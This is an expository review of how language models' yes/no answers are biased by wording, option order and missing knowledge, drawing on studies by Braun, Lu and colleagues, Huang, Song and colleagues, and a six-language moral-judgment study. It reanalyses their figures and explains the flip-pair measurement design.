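Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, since some people are agreeable in general. Sociologists have pointed to status, suggesting that respondents defer to an interviewer who seems to rank above them, but about as many studies failed to find more acquiescence among people of lower status as found it. Krosnick favours a third explanation, satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough. People tend to look first for reasons to agree with a statement, and if they are tired or not very interested, they stop before looking for reasons to disagree. This would explain why acquiescence is more common when questions are hard, when respondents are tired, and over the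 telephone.

It isn't obvious that any of this carries over to a language model, which doesn't get tired. A model could still learn to favor "yes" from text written by people, if "yes" is the more common answer there. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) tested that idea in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* and found biases toward both "yes" and "no", depending on the model family, the questions and the prompt.

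### From "wouldn't you agree" to five wordings

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct search for acquiescence in language models. The researchers turned 176 survey questions with two or more options into leading yes/no questions. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?" The nine models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, showed no consistent human-like pattern. Their answers also shifted when the researchers only added typos, which people can usually ignore, so a shift after rewording was weak evidence of acquiescence.

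Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "yes" to a negative question like "wouldn't you agree?" can be ambiguous, and ran a much larger test. It used 7,595 questions about legal texts, covering seven tasks in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some needed legal judgment, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Others were closer to reading comprehension, such as whether a sentence defines a term. Five models, all since superseded, answered each question in five wordings:

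| Wording | Example | Answer that stands for option A (valid) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "What kind of clause is this?" | "Valid" |
| Yes/no | "Is this clause valid?" | "Yes" |
| Agree | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Yes" |
| Negated | "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" | ambiguous |
| Disagree | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | "No" |

In English, the models said "yes" less often than they had chosen option A in the neutral wording, the opposite of what they would have done if they acquiesced as people do. Switching to the yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to option B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. "Do you agree" had a similar effect, and "don't you agree" had a somewhat smaller one.

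German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. The same change of wording moved the "no" option by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish. Each language had only one task, so it is impossible to tell whether the language or the task was responsible.

The English results so far fit either a tendency to reject statements or a bias towards the word "no". The "disagree" wording should distinguish the two, because "no" then signals agreement with the statement. Braun reports that "no" also increased under this wording for four of the five models. The paper concludes that the models favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement, and that this casts doubt on their reasoning.

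### The baseline for the "disagree" answers

That conclusion depends on what the "no" answers are compared with. In the neutral English wording, Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 2,915 times and option B 479 times. When asked whether it disagreed, it answered "no" 1,390 times. Braun compares these 1,390 answers with the 479 neutral choices of B and calculates an increase of 190%.

But in this wording "no" stands for option A. If the model had kept all its neutral verdicts, it would have said "no" 2,915 times, and a liking for the word would have pushed the count even higher. Instead, it said "no" 52% less often than that. The same comparison for all five models, from Braun's counts, gives:

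| Model (English tasks) | Neutral choices of A | "No" to "do you disagree" | Change as published, against B | Change against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 1,390 | +190% | −52% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 734 | +6% | −73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 1,605 | +292% | −46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 269 | −83% | −85% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,476 | +17% | −31% |

Every model answers "no" less often than in the baseline that matches the word's meaning. A tendency to reject the statement predicts this drop, whereas a preference for the word "no" predicts a rise. The tendency to reject also predicts the extra "no" answers to the plain yes/no and "agree" questions.

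Comparing answers to "Do you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?" is another way to check for a bias toward "yes" or "no", and it doesn't need the neutral wording. A model that sticks to one verdict on an item will say "no" to exactly one of the two questions, so half of its answers should be "no". GPT-4o answers "no" 51% of the time. The other four models do so between 35% and 40% of the time, so if they favour either word in these questions, it is "yes".

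Three things make this less tidy than it looks.

The neutral question always listed option A first, while the yes/no instructions listed "yes" first and "no" second. In the "disagree" wording, the answer that stands for A therefore moved from first place to second. A preference for whichever option comes first would account for some of the fall. (It wouldn't account for the drop between the neutral and the plain yes/no question, where the answer for A comes first both times.)

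Some models also seem to have misread "disagree". When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence defines a term, Gemma answered "yes" for 522 of the 691 true definitions but only 231 of the 646 other sentences. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral had the same backwards pattern. These models were probably answering something closer to "Is this a definition?", so their "yes" meant that the sentence was one. Without the definition task, "no" answers still fall for all five models, by 40% to 79%.

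Finally, "yes" and "no" may be swapped in Braun's published table, because the text describes inverting the "disagree" answers before counting them. The detailed results make this unlikely. On one task about confidentiality agreements, Gemma answered 80 of 82 plain yes/no questions correctly. Its "disagree" answers also make sense when read literally, with "yes" for 40 of the 41 false statements and only 2 of the 41 true ones. If the labels were swapped, Gemma would have got 79 of these 82 answers wrong. Even with the labels swapped, four of the five models would say "no" less often than in A, but three of the five would say "no" to more than half of the agree/disagree questions.

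### One task and most of the shift

The case for a general tendency to reject statements is weaker than the table suggests, because the models favored option A under the neutral wording. Option A was correct for 1,679 of the 3,394 English items, or about half, but the models chose it for 52% to 88% of the items.

Much of this excess comes from a single task with 1,246 items, half of them clauses that limit a party's liability. The neutral question was what the clause specified about liability, and the allowed answers were "Cap" and "Uncapped". Mistral answered "Cap" every time, and Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemma did so for about 95% or more of the clauses. This may be because neither label fits a clause about another subject well. When the question was whether the clause specified a cap, each of the five models answered "yes" only 209 to 698 times.

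For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma, this task accounts for 72% to 86% of the English shift from A towards "no". For Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, it accounts for more than 100%, because over the other six tasks combined, those two models said "yes" slightly more often than they had chosen option A.

The pattern changes again when the models' answers are compared with the correct answers instead of with their answers to the neutral wording. On the plain yes/no questions, all five models said "yes" too often about definitions, and four said it too rarely about liability caps. Across the English tasks combined, three models said "no" too often and two said it too rarely. The models seem more likely to be applying a separate criterion to each task than falling back on one default answer. They may, for instance, read "defining a term" loosely and "a cap on liability" strictly.

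Braun's data show that turning a question into a yes/no question can greatly change the answers. They are fairly good evidence against a bias towards the word "no" in these five models, but only modest evidence for a tendency to reject statements. Hasan and colleagues also found that, on questions about inference, some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", which would be hard to reconcile with a universal lean towards "no".

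### Yes/no answers compared with ratings

Researchers can also look for a tendency to reject statements by keeping the statement the same and changing the answer format. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 210 statements about values and policy, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The prompt described a survey respondent's age, politics and education, and the models had to answer as that person. In one condition they rated their support from 0 to 10, and in another they answered yes for support or no for opposition.

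If every rating above the midpoint counts as support, the models supported 74.5% of the statements on the scale but only 60.7% with yes/no answers. Both formats used the same statements and imagined respondents, so a preference about content can't explain the gap. People seem to shift the other way. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to answer yes in a two-way format than on a scale.

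The word "no" doesn't seem to explain much of the gap either. Lu and colleagues also replaced the two words with digits. Support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The average, 62.2%, is only 1.5 points above the yes/no figure. In their fitted statistical model, the lean towards opposing is −1.015 in log-odds (95% interval −1.736 to −0.359). On that estimate, a statement rated at the exact middle of the scale would get support only about 27% of the time in a two-way format. They found no clear preference for either digit. But they never made "no" mean support, so this experiment didn't test the word itself.

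The scale could also be the format that distorts the results. If models readily give sixes and sevens, many lukewarm ratings will count as support. Without a correct answer to compare against, we can't tell which format is more accurate.

The second experiment had something to compare with, because eight people had already rated the mood of the 213 news headlines it used. This time the models had to say whether each headline was positive or negative:

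| Format | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 39.9% |
| Letters K and L, each meaning "positive" half the time | 24.6% |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" (so "no" means positive) | 59.3% |

Compared with the human ratings, the models' scale ratings had no systematic lean, but their two-way answers leaned towards "negative". For headlines, at least, the two-way format seems to cause this lean.

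The last two rows show a separate effect. The models answered "no" for about 77% of the headlines when asked whether the headline was positive, and for 59% when asked whether it was negative. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the word "No", with a fitted size of −1.320. But a tendency to reject statements would also produce these numbers, because answering "no" to "Is this headline negative?" rejects the statement that the headline is negative. These two questions can't separate the two tendencies, and neither can "Is the clause valid?" and "Is the clause void?"

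### Opposite wordings in six languages

Personality questionnaires also mix items where agreement counts towards a trait with reverse-keyed items where agreement counts against it. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared the profiles that 56 models produced on the two kinds of item and concluded that their answers depended more on a response bias than on any stable trait.

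A model can apparently contradict itself on opposite items without misreading a "not". Reverse-keyed items often contain one, so misread negation was a likely explanation, as it was for Braun's "disagree" questions. But when the researchers kept only the reverse-keyed items without negation in a 300-item questionnaire, the correlations between forward- and reverse-keyed items changed by only −0.03 to +0.08.

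The largest test of opposite wordings is *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, from October 2026. It collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to questions on up to 105 short moral stories. In most cases, the models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Each question came in two versions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" The questions were in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French.

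The researchers measured the lean as follows. Let p be the share of replies that judge the act wrong when the question is "wrong?", and q the share that judge it wrong when the question is "right?". In the first case a "yes" judges the act wrong, and in the second a "no" does. The lean is

b = (p − q) / 2.

A model whose judgments don't depend on the wording has b = 0. If it answers "no" too readily, p is too low and q too high, so b is negative. The average was −0.11, a gap of 22 percentage points between the two versions. The models answered "yes" about 39% of the time and "no" about 61%, on pairs of questions that should have produced equal numbers of each. All 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no", whereas the direction varied in Braun's study. The averages ranged from −0.05 for the two GPT-6 models to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B.

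Some of this lean may be reasonable. If Finn did something harmless, "no" is a reasonable answer to "Was it wrong?" and arguably to "Was it right?", since "right" can suggest praiseworthy. The lean was larger for acceptable acts than for clear violations, but it didn't come only from harmless acts, so the ambiguity of "right" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

With negative questions, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?", the lean changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations. A simple bias toward the word "no" should have survived the rewording. Instead, the connection between the word and the verdict changed. The models had to begin with yes or no and then finish the sentence, so the researchers could compare the opening word with the rest. When they interpreted the opening word by a fixed rule, it conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3%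 of replies to negative ones. A "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous in the same way as a "yes" to "Is it not correct that …?" in the test by Hasan and colleagues.

The meaning of "yes" depended heavily on the wording. After English questions beginning "Don't you think…?", the models used "yes" to affirm the judgment named in the question 99% of the time. After "Do you not agree…?" and similar questions, they did so only 22% of the time. The ambiguity that Braun worried about is real, but "don't you agree" may be one of the less ambiguous phrasings.

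Another result from the same study counts against a general tendency to reject statements. When the models chose between two lettered sentences, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", they leaned slightly towards the judgment named in the question, by 0.08 on average, and again in every combination of model and language. If they tended to reject whatever judgment the question named, they should have leaned away from it. A bias towards the word "no" is therefore a more plausible explanation for these newer models than it was for Braun's.

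Comparing yes/no answers with lettered choices can't prove that the words "yes" and "no" cause the bias. Lettered choices remove those words, but they also replace the single statement the model had to accept or reject with several statements to choose from. A model that is reluctant to endorse a lone statement might have no trouble picking the better of two. To isolate the effect of the word, a tester has to keep the statement and the verdict fixed, change only the word that expresses the verdict, and vary the order of the options separately.

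## Separating the word, its position and the verdict

The closest thing to such an experiment followed from a finding about moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that a model's advice could depend on whether "yes" or "no" endorsed an action. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model that leans towards "no" will say no when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also when asked whether to stay on it, so its advice reverses although the situation is the same.

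### Four studies of moral advice

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes the four studies in the paper. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) answered the same 22 questions. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Compared with people, the models were more altruistic on the group problems and favoured inaction more strongly on the dilemmas.

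To distinguish a leaning towards inaction from a leaning towards "no", the second study used logically equivalent rewordings, with 474 new participants. Answering "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting?", for example, means getting up and helping. The models showed both leanings, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In a preprint of the paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder name GPT-4o as the one model that did not lean towards "no". The third study found the same two leanings in everyday conflicts taken from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?"

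The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the leanings come from: one with only its initial training, one tuned as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot leaned towards inaction and "no". This is some evidence that chatbot training causes the problem, though it comes from a single model family. A version that answered almost at random would also show no lean, so the evidence is stronger if the other two versions were responding to the dilemmas.

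### Why the opposite question isn't enough

As with the headlines that Lu and colleagues used, a model might answer "no" to both questions about the meeting because it favours the word or because it tends to reject whatever the question names. If both questions end with "Answer yes or no", it might also answer "no" because it favours the last option in the prompt.

Repeating a question doesn't remove the lean, because repetition only averages out random variation. Cheung and colleagues sampled each item hundreds of times and the lean remained, as we would expect if the question causes it.

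Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, tried to separate the three explanations. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang also calculated from their data that rewording moved people's choices by about 12 percentage points on average, but not particularly towards "no".

### A flip pair, worked through

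Huang's basic unit is a *flip pair*, two questions that differ in one word: "Do you approve…?" and "Do you oppose…?", followed by the same act. Let p₊ be the share of replies that support the act when the question says "approve", so that "yes" supports it. Let p₋ be the share that support it when the question says "oppose", so that "no" supports it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋.

The first quantity, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always for it). A lean towards "yes" or "no" raises one share and lowers the other, so it tends to cancel out of z. The second quantity, b, measures that lean. It is twice the measure used in the six-language study of moral stories, so that study's average of −0.11 would be −0.22 here. Negative values again mean too many "no" answers.

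Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of an act, and "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it opposes the act. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = +0.10, very slightly in favour, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.50. The model would seem firmly against the act if we used only the "approve" question, and firmly for it if we used only the "oppose" question.

To find out how much of the bias comes from position, the tester asks both questions again with "Answer no or yes" at the end. The model might then reply like this:

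| Order in the prompt | "Yes" to "approve" | "No" to "oppose" | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | 30% | 80% | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| No, then yes | 45% | 65% | +0.10 | −0.20 |

A pull towards the last option favours "no" in the top row and "yes" in the bottom row. The effect of position is therefore half the difference between the two biases, (−0.50 + 0.20)/2 = −0.15. The average of the two biases, −0.35, is the bias that remains when position is balanced. The position effect and this remaining bias add up to −0.50, the bias in the usual order.

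The remaining −0.35 still combines any preference for the word "no" with any preference for rejecting. Huang then replaced the words with letters, using "A" for yes and "B" for no in half the prompts and the reverse in the other half. Varying the letter assignment, the verb and the order of the options gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. It also cancels the model's opinion of the act, because affirming supports the act in half the versions and opposes it in the other half. The resulting average measures the model's preference for the affirmative verdict. A positive value means the model tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, and a negative value means it tends to reject it.

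The balancing matters because models can also be biased toward particular letters. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' answers.

For comparison, Huang also had each model rate how acceptable the act and its alternative were. The scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, either its high or its low end was favourable, and the question used the word "acceptable", "right" or "should". Combined with the choice of which course to rate, these variations make 24 conditions. The score θ (theta) is the difference between the two ratings, averaged over conditions and expressed on the same −1 to +1 scale as z. A model that gave the act 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4 would have a θ of +0.3.

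### Sonnet 4.5 and the word "no"

The later version of Huang's study covers ten models in 23 configurations, mostly different reasoning settings, with 1,353,104 calls in all. Two dilemmas about a vet made several models refuse to answer, so the main comparisons use the other 18. The yes/no figures average over 12 phrasings of the question. This is a selection:

| Model and reasoning setting | b with "yes" first | Word and verdict | Position | Affirmative verdict, A/B labels |
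|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, none | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
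| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, high | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

A bias of −0.91 means that Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the questions, averaged over "approve" and "oppose". With "no" first in the prompt, the same figures imply a bias of −0.48, or about 74% "no". The order of the options therefore affected the bias, but most of the bias came from a tendency to answer "no" in either order.

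When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, it showed almost no bias toward either verdict. A tendency to reject what the question proposes should have persisted after the change of labels, so a preference for the word "no" is the best explanation for most of the −0.70. The model still strongly favored one of the letters, apparently B, which it chose about 70% of the time, but the design keeps that preference out of the verdict figure.

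Results with other labels support the same explanation, since Sonnet 4.6 favoured the no-like label more as it came closer to a real "no". The model gave usable answers for all 18 dilemmas, and its pull towards the no-like label was −0.10 with A/B, −0.05 with 1/2, −0.19 with plus and minus signs, −0.24 with the Chinese words for yes and no, and −0.39 with "I do" and "I do not".

The size of Sonnet 4.5's bias is less certain than its direction. Huang counted only complete sets of four answers, and just 43% of Sonnet 4.5's planned sets were complete. Whether the model gave a usable answer also depended on the order of the words. When asked whether it opposed the act, it gave a usable answer 98% of the time with "yes" first but only 56% with "no" first. Its result with letters is based on only 11 dilemmas.

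The models also don't all lean towards "no". With reasoning off, b was −0.91 in Sonnet 4.5, −0.27 in Sonnet 4.6 and +0.07 in Sonnet 5.

### GPT-5.6-Luna's missing bias

With A/B labels, GPT-5.6-Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict was +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58), the largest in the study. It affirmed about 71% of the questions, even though affirming meant supporting the act in half of them and opposing it in the other half. The result held up with other labels, as all 15 estimates across five pairs of labels and three reasoning settings were positive, from +0.16 to +0.42. On yes/no questions, the model's bias was −0.08, with an interval that included zero, so a tester who used only those questions would probably conclude that it had no answer prior worth worrying about.

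This contradicts the abstract of the paper's first version, which reported a verdict attachment of about zero for every frontier model. The change seems to come from the choice of models. The first version tested Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort and two Gemini models. In the later data, the verdict attachment of those models at comparable settings is still between −0.06 and +0.05. The clear exceptions are Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Luna, which the first version did not test.

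Luna's +0.42 is harder to interpret. If the effects simply add, a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" must be offsetting the +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict in the yes/no questions, leaving −0.03. But then Luna should also favour other no-like labels, and it didn't. At the same reasoning setting, its label pull was +0.02 with the Chinese words and +0.29, towards "I do", with "I do" and "I do not".

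Another possibility is that the lettered format itself encourages affirmation. The prompt still uses the words "yes" and "no" to explain what the letters stand for, so the model could favour the option described as "yes" without printing the word. The A/B result also comes from eight versions of one basic phrasing, while the yes/no result covers 12 phrasings. In the six-language study, too, models leaned slightly towards the judgment named in the question when they chose between lettered sentences, and towards "no" when they answered yes or no.

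Huang's follow-up makes it doubtful that the attachment is a stable trait. It reversed each question by asking about the opposite course of action, such as staying in the meeting rather than leaving, instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, while the part of its yes/no bias due to word and verdict went from −0.03 to −0.29. For Sonnet 4.5, that part went from −0.70 to −0.85. Luna's average stance barely moved when Huang repeated identical prompts, so random variation probably doesn't explain the changes. The two ways of reversing a question evidently measure somewhat different things.

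### What happens when models reason first

Reasoning greatly reduced bias in the most biased models. With up to 8,000 reasoning tokens, b fell from −0.91 to −0.22 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.42 for Haiku 4.5. At maximum effort, b for Opus 5 went from −0.32 to −0.04. Luna's bias toward the affirmative verdict also shrank, from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.23 at high effort.

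GPT-5.4 mini is a counterexample. Its bias towards "yes" was +0.01 without reasoning, +0.19 at low effort and +0.11 at high effort, so reasoning seems to have introduced the bias.

The model often did not do the reasoning that Huang requested. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and with an allowance of 8,000 tokens it used a median of seven. Its similar scores at those settings therefore show little about the effect of reasoning.

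At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 did reason, using a median of 656 tokens. The scoring code rejected 2,400 of its 6,912 yes/no replies. All but one of those gave a clear answer inside emphasis marks, with a full stop before the closing marks. Accepting these clear answers changes the bias from −0.18 to −0.13.

### A small bias can mean a firm opinion

Because p₊ and p₋ both lie between 0 and 1, |b| cannot exceed 1 − |z|. A model with a stance of +0.9 towards an act can have a bias of at most 0.1. Gemini 3 Flash had an average stance of +0.83 with A/B labels, so its average bias in that format could not have exceeded 0.17, however susceptible it was to wording. Its near-zero measured bias is therefore weak evidence that it would also be steady on questions it found difficult.

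Huang therefore fitted a curve that separates susceptibility from opinion:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)).

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, m is how far the wording shifts the model along that scale, and s is how gradually its answers change from one side to the other. For Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the fit for word and verdict gives m = −0.42 and s = 0.38. On a dilemma where Haiku's ratings favor neither side (θ = 0), the formula predicts support of 25% under "approve" and 75% under "oppose", a bias of −0.50. When θ is +0.8, it predicts 74% and 96%, and the bias shrinks to about −0.23.

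In principle, m and s should let a tester predict the bias on new dilemmas. Huang tried this with Haiku on ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before looking at the yes/no answers. The predicted part for word and verdict was −0.44 and the observed part −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result −0.32. Both predictions were therefore off by 0.05, whereas assuming that the old averages would stay the same would have been off by about 0.09 for word and verdict and 0.01 for position. The predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The curve is a reasonable description of why bias is greatest on close calls, but this test gives little reason to prefer it to plain averages for forecasting.

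### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also dropped the fixed answers and had the models state in their own words the one course of action they would take, without using yes, no or a letter. Language models from two companies then classified the 23,035 replies, which came from 21 of the 23 configurations, by the course of action chosen.

The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had chosen a course, not which one it had chosen. Huang checked 120 deliberately difficult cases by hand and found the same weakness. The hand labels for whether a reply had chosen a course matched one judge's 88% of the time and the other's 78%.

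High agreement between judges means that the choices in the free text were easy to identify, which removes one common objection to that format, but it doesn't show that the choices were unbiased. The free-text choices correlated strongly with the ratings across dilemmas (median 0.87) and equally well with the balanced yes/no stance, which is better evidence that they were unbiased. Yes/no questions with balanced wording therefore produce much the same ordering of the dilemmas as a format without yes or no.

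### Whether the ratings are a fair reference

These dilemmas have no answer key, so a non-zero b shows that a model's answers depend on the wording, but not which answer was mistaken. A test with correct answers can pair opposite items and also check accuracy. Answers to the dilemmas can even be inconsistent without either being mistaken, as could also happen with "wrong" and "right". Someone undecided may neither approve of an act nor oppose it, and would score −1 on b.

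Huang replies that 97.5% of the free-text answers committed to a course of action, but the prompt told the models that they had to decide. The results with letters are a stronger reply, because if Sonnet 4.5 had been expressing neutrality, it should also have rejected both statements when answering with A and B. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both without reasoning, were close to undecided on nearly all 18 dilemmas, yet only Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards "no", which also suggests that the lean did not express neutrality.

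The ratings have two advantages as a reference. Changing the form of the rating question typically moved θ by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while each configuration's scores spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 points available. And because θ is the difference between two ratings, a model that rates everything six or seven does not get a higher θ. That tendency may have distorted the ratings that Lu and colleagues compared with yes/no answers.

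But consistent ratings are not necessarily meaningful. Nemotron, a small open-weight model from Nvidia that Huang tested separately, had a fairly low spread between forms mainly because it rated almost everything near the midpoint. Models with consistent ratings can also disagree with each other. On a dilemma about Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, while the other leading models averaged −0.67. Huang read a sample of its replies and concluded that it really held the minority view. Rating an act as acceptable also differs from approving of it, since a person can find two courses of action acceptable and still have to choose one.

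Each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas, so the error margins are probably too narrow as well. In Huang's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time on average and 63% in the worst case. Margins that are too narrow hardly matter for a bias of −0.91, but they do matter for the many estimates close to zero.

The ratings are least helpful for dilemmas on which a model leans only slightly either way. If θ is +0.05 and a different scale or wording can easily move it by 0.15, we can't tell from the ratings whether the model supports the act. These are also the dilemmas on which its answer changes most when the question uses "oppose" instead of "approve".

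## Default answers when the model does not know

A model may not know the answer to a factual question, just as it may be undecided about a dilemma. If it tends to say "no" when it doesn't know whether a statement is true, a reader can't tell that "no" from the one it gives when it knows the statement is false.

One hypothesis is that an answer prior acts mainly as a fallback, deciding the answer when the model has little evidence. The model should then favor its default answer more on harder questions. That pattern is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because a bias of constant size can also produce it. Suppose a bias lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1 on every question, and knowing a fact adds 4 if the statement is true and subtracts 4 if it is false. On a test of known facts where half the statements are true, the model answers "no" 52% of the time. When it has no evidence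 either way, it answers "no" 73% of the time.

The false alarm rate can distinguish this constant push from a default that gets stronger when the model lacks knowledge. With the constant push in the example, the model says "yes" to under 1% of the false statements it knows about and 27% of those it knows nothing about, so losing knowledge raises the false alarm rate. If the rate falls instead, the lack of knowledge must itself push the model toward "no".

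### Sorting questions by what each model knows

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in seven datasets into known, wrongly known and missing for each of four models, since replaced by newer ones. Three of the datasets already had yes/no questions. For these, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", and the researchers kept a question only if the model made the same choice with the options in three different orders. The other four datasets asked for a short answer, such as a name. The model gave one or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o compared the answer with the correct one.

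The researchers next put every question in two formats. One was a plain yes/no question, such as "Did Jan Francis play Penny in *Just Good Friends*?" The other offered two statements, one matching "yes" and one matching "no", and the model picked one. For the short-answer datasets, they built yes-items from the correct answer and no-items from a wrong answer written by GPT-4o, in nearly equal numbers. For each format they calculated

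Δ = accuracy on no-items − accuracy on yes-items,

and from the two values the *negative bias score*:

score = ½ (Δ for yes/no − Δ for the choice of statements).

On a half-and-half test this has a simple meaning. If a model says "no" to 80% of the questions but picks the negative statement for only 55% of them, its score is 0.25. These are the averages over the seven datasets, calculated from the paper's appendix:

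| Model | Known | Wrongly known | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

(The appendix's summary would give Llama 0.40 in the last column, but it has two numbers swapped.)

For three of the four models, the bias was clearly largest where knowledge was missing. What changed was mostly its size. The score was above zero in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset where knowledge was missing, but also in 22 of the 28 where the model knew the answer. (The paper's text gives 85.7% for the first figure, which would be 24.)

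The sorting has two weaknesses. First, the models reasoned step by step when the researchers tested their knowledge but answered the basic yes/no test immediately, so a "known" fact may be one that a model could only work out step by step. Second, the missing group contains the questions on which a model answered that it did not know. A model that is cautious about a topic might both say it does not know and answer "no" more often, even if it had a decent guess.

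### Less knowledge and fewer false alarms

The negative bias score can't separate a constant push from a stronger default, but the same appendix can. In the four short-answer datasets, Δ and the F1 scores together determine the hit rate and the false alarm rate, provided that nearly every reply was a yes or a no. The averages are:

| Model | Hit rate, known | Hit rate, missing | False alarm rate, known | False alarm rate, missing |
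|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 26% | 25% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 45% | 41% | 30% |

The false alarm rate fell for three models and stayed level for GPT-4o. A constant tendency to say "no" would have raised it. The models seem to have treated unfamiliarity as a reason to say "no", whether or not the statement was true. Mistral did this too, but its bias score does not show the change because it also chose the negative statement more often when choosing between statements.

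This comparison uses different questions for the two groups, and GPT-4o's invented answers may have been easier to reject in one group. A stricter test would check how a model's answers change with its uncertainty within one kind of question. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) ran a similar test on models that grade other models' replies. These graders tend to give higher scores in languages with less training data. If uncertainty alone caused the high scores, less predictable text should also have scored higher within each of the 23 languages. It didn't consistently score higher, and in two categories of chat it mostly scored lower.

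Difficulty does not always push models towards "no", either. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), models said "yes" more often as pairs of animal pictures became easier to confuse. But on the hardest pairs, the average d′ was below zero for all five species, meaning that the models said "yes" more often when the correct answer was no than when it was yes. Those pictures gave the models misleading evidence rather than no evidence.

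### Context, "I don't know" and reasoning

If missing knowledge causes the bias, supplying that knowledge should reduce it. When Song and colleagues added a text containing the answer, the bias score in the missing group fell from 0.35 to 0.09 for Llama and from 0.28 to 0.10 for Qwen. Context also helped with some facts the models had wrong. Qwen first denied that Jan Francis played Penny, but answered "yes" when given an article about the series.

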